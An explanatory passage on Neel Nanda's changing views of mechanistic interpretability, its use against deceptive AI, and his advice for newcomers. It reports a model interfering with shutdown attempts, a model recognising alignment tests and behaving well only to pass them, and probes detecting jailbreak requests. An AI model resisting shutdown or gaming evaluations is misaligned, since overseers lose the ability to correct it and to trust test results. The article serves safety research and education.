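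Tegmark and Omohundro also claimed that their approach was the only path to controllable AI of this kind. They argued from Gödel's completeness theorem, which they took to imply that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But the theorem is about formal descriptions, and a proof protects people only as far as the description matches the real hardware and the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro listed that match among the problems still to solve.

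### How Nanda changed his mind

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay supporting the ambitious version of the field. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He argued that if developers could look inside models, they might systematically block all jailbreaks instead of discovering them one at a time.

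Nanda (2025) wrote on May 5, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that he used to see interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He no longer expected safeguards that reliable. He still thought a capable deceptive model could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, but he now thought people who made this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behavior. Superposition and errors in their tools can cause researchers to miss things, so finding no deception does not prove that there is none.

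A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. There was also an objection in principle, that a reconstruction can copy things from the original that nobody has noticed, and that many pieces that make sense separately may do something unexpected together.

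In the second Future of Life Institute episode, Docker had asked whether AI models would resist interpretation and whether the research was moving fast enough. Nanda's answers in 2025 were discouraging. He thought high confidence was out of reach even if models could not deliberately disguise their thoughts. One commenter was more hopeful on this point because companies put much more effort into training what a model says than into shaping its activations, which might therefore be less misleading.

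Nanda did not expect human researchers to achieve high reliability before the arrival of superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. He made an exception for research by AI systems, because he could not predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" might achieve.

In July he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal." "Mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful," he said, provided that developers combined it with other safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all fail on the same models, one in ten still gets through. Interpretability is therefore useful here if it catches models that behavioral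 tests miss.

### Simple tools and real audits

By then, the technique that most impressed Nanda was one of the simplest, the probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, much like the reading in the honesty example, and flags the input if the total is high enough. This costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated the activations. The low cost matters to a company that wants to monitor every conversation, since a monitor that cost as much to run as Google's Gemini would double the budget for Gemini.

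Wiblin mentioned a result in which probes had detected harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda said this was technically true but less impressive than it sounded. The probes detected that a user had asked for something harmful, such as help with cybercrime, while using a jailbreak. They did not detect harmful intentions in the model. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but the probes could still detect the harmful request from the model's activations. Nobody had yet had much chance to design jailbreaks that would also fool the probes.

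Sometimes researchers didn't need to look at activations. Nanda's team investigated a model that had interfered with attempts to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before answering, and found that it was trying to finish the math problems it had been set. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. This fits the complaint that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, which was made in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a response to an earlier list of Nanda's.

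But written reasoning can also mislead. In another study, which Nanda co-authored, when researchers reversed the order of two items in a question, models sometimes gave contradictory answers and wrote a plausible justification for each. Nanda considered visible reasoning extremely useful but fragile, and warned against doing anything that would make it impossible to monitor.

The clearest success in an audit came from changing activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Its researchers found a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it from the activations, the same kind of operation that Hendrycks had described, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the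 perfect score was misleading, but it doesn't tell us how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since the change only partly removed the awareness and may have affected other things. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

Anthropic's audit supports the first half of his 2023 argument, because looking inside the model exposed something important that was not apparent from its good behavior. No one had to reverse engineer the model, which is why Nanda (2025) used the audit as his main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. There he announced that his Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress on a practical task. The team would try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when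 those failed.

Other researchers still want the full explanation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls Leo Gao's *Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* the main statement of this view, and suggests that both sides are missing something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that practical tasks make interpretability compete with methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. One reader of Nanda's announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used.

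Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but afterward it could not say what the better scores meant. Still, the team did not say that ambitious work should stop.

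## How should a newcomer start?

Nanda came to mechanistic interpretability from pure mathematics, and Docker asked how much the field would appeal to other mathematicians. Nanda replied that it has little deep theory of its own. He had mostly brought with him a way of thinking that involves reasoning about an abstract object and then trying hard to find out whether he is right.

Nanda considered linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, the most important subject, and he wanted researchers to understand it very deeply. Probability, calculus and information theory (the mathematics of measuring uncertainty) also help. More advanced mathematics is occasionally useful, as representation theory was in his work on group composition, but he stressed that people without a mathematics background do great work. In a guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly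 overestimate the actual core skills required."

### Choosing a field

Nanda used to worry about finding "the one true agenda" in AI alignment. By 2023 he thought this was essentially impossible for such a complicated and disputed problem. If several kinds of work seem pretty good, he said, people should choose the one they are comparatively best at. He had tried other areas of AI safety and hadn't liked them. Because he chose by enjoyment and ability, he would do the same work whether the risk from AI was "a big deal" or "an overwhelmingly enormous deal."

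A newcomer can enjoy a field that doesn't need more people, though. By July 2025 Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, according to Wiblin's summary of their conversation. That September, in his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, he suggested that people motivated by safety also look at more neglected areas, such as AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy.

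A reader of the guide asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda recommended trying the basics first, perhaps in a small weekend project, because this would teach people more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading would. He said people often obsess over the best option and "forget the step where they actually need to do something."

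### Forming a view of AI risk

Docker also asked how Nanda had formed his own opinions about AI. Nanda said it had mostly happened gradually, through reading, talking to people and criticizing research. As an exercise, he recommended taking an argument by someone you respect and reducing it to a tree of claims that shows which ones depend on which. He thought this helped even people who made little effort to judge each claim, although criticizing the claims was a valuable next step.

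He gave a short argument that can serve as an example. It concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The first three numbered claims are his, and the fourth is one that the argument also needs:

- A powerful AI system may do serious harm by pursuing bad goals.
  - It will have goals.
    - (1) Developers will train it with reinforcement learning.
    - (2) Reinforcement learning will give it goals.
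  - (3) The goals will be bad, since nothing guarantees good ones.
  - (4) It will be able to act on them, and nobody will stop it in time.

The first claim was a guess in February 2023, but in September 2025 Nanda wrote that all frontier models were trained this way. The second is less certain, because a model might learn habits that earn rewards without having any goal beyond the task in front of it. The third also needs more support. Bad goals aren't likely just because nothing guarantees good ones, especially since developers choose what to reward. But developers may reward the wrong thing by accident, as when people give high ratings to agreeable falsehoods.

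The tree also shows which disagreements matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives claim 1 a probability of 90%, claim 2 a probability of 50% if claim 1 is true, and claim 3 a probability of 40% if both are true. The chance of a system with bad goals arising in this way is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. Becoming certain of claim 1 would raise this only to 20%, while raising claim 2 to 80% would raise it to about 29%, so this person should spend more time on claim 2. The chance of harm arising in this way is lower than 18%, because it also depends on claim 4, though AI could cause harm in other ways.

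Nanda contrasted this kind of understanding with believing that AI is dangerous because Yudkowsky says so and is really smart. Someone who knows the steps in the argument can tell what would follow if they changed their mind about one. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he refuses to give a public estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because people rely too much on what prominent researchers say. He pointed out that being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting.

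A clear tree can still be wrong. Nanda distinguished feeling confident in a belief from being right on a "cosmic scorecard" drawn up a hundred years later, when people know what happened. He thought people often confused the two.

People's friends can add to the confusion. Nanda had deliberately made friends who worked on AI risk, which made an unusual career feel more normal to him. He called this a double-edged sword, because it is hard to recognize a false belief when everyone around you shares it, but he thought it had been worthwhile on balance. He also said that, although he had recently seen some good attempts, he rarely came across well-reasoned arguments from people who dismissed the risk. That may be partly because of his choice of friends, so anyone following his example would do well to seek out such arguments.

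### Hypothesis, code, result

One of the things Nanda enjoyed most about his work was how quickly he could test an idea. An example he gave Wiblin in 2025 shows how small such a test can be. A researcher wants to know which part of a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball:

1. Ask the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and save its activations.
2. Ask the same question about Babe Ruth, but replace the activations in one part of the model with those saved from the Jordan question.
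3. See whether the answer changes from baseball to basketball. If it does, that part probably helps supply the fact.

Researchers call this activation patching. If nothing changes, they can try another part right away.

The second Future of Life Institute episode ends with about four minutes on how listeners can help. It has no transcript, so the advice here comes from Nanda's guide from that time, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*. He told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. Once they know the basics, they should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes. A free online notebook is enough for models of up to about 300 million parameters. He advised beginners against using models too large for a single graphics processor, because setting them up would take time away from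 the research.

Nanda had written a series of posts, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, for people who needed a question to work on. He told Docker that the field had so many open questions that he had challenged himself to find 200, and had probably ended up with more. His guide advised beginners to pick a problem rated A or B that excited them, since their sense of what should be easy would be "wildly, wildly miscalibrated." They could also try their five favorites for a day or two each and continue with the best. He wanted a first project to be fun and teach them something, and did not expect it to produce important research. Anyone who found the list overwhelming could start by reproducing a paper they liked.

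He wrote a shorter version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, for a hackathon, to fit all this into a weekend. Participants would watch a video about transformers, copy a notebook of working code, skim the problems and start working.

Fast experiments can also produce false explanations quickly. According to the longer guide, the most common mistake among junior researchers is giving an elaborate explanation where a simple one would do, which Nanda had also warned Docker about. Nanda told them to make many small changes to a prompt and look for results that would prove their explanations wrong. The dispute over group composition shows that experienced researchers need this advice too.

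### What he changed

Nanda's 2025 guide still emphasized linear algebra and learning by doing, but it changed the advice on what to study. He no longer recommended small networks trained on mathematical tasks, including the kind he was known for studying. Researchers had already shown that such networks can sometimes be understood, and he doubted that more detailed findings would apply to real models. Finding a circuit was no longer enough for a good paper, because researchers who found one often had no idea what to do next. He also criticized the many papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

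Nanda later came to prefer research on strange or worrying behavior in real models. In early 2025, the first topic in *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited about* was models that reason at length before answering, which had barely existed when he spoke to Docker. His preference also changed because he had lost faith in complete reverse engineering. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, he now starts from the obstacles to safe advanced AI and looks for parts of the problem that people can study in today's models, such as how to stop a model from realizing that it is being tested.

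He made an exception for practice projects, which don't have to be original. So a problem from the 2023 list may still be a good exercise, even if the answer would no longer interest many researchers.

The recommended methods have also changed. Direct logit attribution, which Nanda had used to explain his daily work to Docker, is now only "nice-to-have." Activation patching and probes are essential, and beginners should know how to use a sparse autoencoder but don't need to train one. They should also try talking to the model and reading its reasoning, which Nanda often considers the right first step.

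One of the new exercises is to make a model sound happier. The beginner has an AI write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes should make its text more cheerful, and a second AI can rate the results. This is a simple form of the method Hendrycks described to Docker in 2023.

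The biggest practical difference is the role of AI assistants. In the earlier guide, Nanda mentioned ChatGPT and the coding assistant Copilot mainly as help with a charting program. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that it was a mistake to try to enter a field without using language models. He had seen his mentees improve strikingly over six months, and credited much of that to better models.

Nanda advised people to use language models actively. Rather than ask for a summary of a paper, they should explain it in their own words and ask the model what they missed. Because models tend to flatter, people could pretend somebody else had written the text. When Nanda tried this on a blog post, the feedback had sections titled "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance." He said people learning to code should write the code themselves and use the AI only as a tutor.

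Nanda expected this part of his guide to go out of date fast, and some of it has. He described 2025 models as good at junior-level work and poor at expert-level work, but current models can do much more. His advice to write code while learning has lasted better, because a researcher who can't follow an experiment will struggle to notice when an AI has got it wrong.

The new guide also has a stricter timetable. Beginners should spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, and after each sprint they should drop the project unless it is going very well. The earlier guide already recommended short trials, so the new timetable mostly refines that advice.

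Some skills take much longer to learn than others. People find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but may need months to learn whether a project was a good idea. Nanda therefore tells beginners to practice running experiments first and not to worry about choosing projects well. They can borrow an idea from a mentor or extend an existing paper.

### Mentors and their students

Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. His students work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read their code. He offers judgment about which experiments to run and when to give up. That judgment takes years to acquire, but he can share it quickly.

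Getting a MATS place with Neel Nanda is hard. In his 2025 call, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and write up what they had learned. About 32 would join a five-week online phase, and about eight of them would continue to 12 weeks of in-person research. The online phase for summer 2026 was the same size, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

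By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 people and supervised more than 30 papers through the MATS program. Seven of the 50 were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were leading research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS now says he has worked with about 60 people. It also reports that 75% of all participants from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

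These figures describe people who had already done well in a demanding selection process, so they are weak evidence of an average beginner's prospects. They also don't show how many would have found similar jobs without the program. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. More encouragingly for newcomers, five of the eight people in one of Nanda's 2025 groups had started with little experience of the field.

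Nanda suggests that people who don't get a place write to junior researchers instead of famous ones, since junior researchers have more time and can still give useful advice. A short email with a specific question about a paper is more likely to get an answer than a request for mentorship. He also recommends publishing good work, because he thinks employers care more about the quality of the work than where somebody did it.

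He told 80,000 Hours that his success was "mostly luck," because he had joined a tiny field just before it grew and quickly became one of its most experienced members. The field now has hundreds of researchers, so a newcomer can't count on the same advantage.
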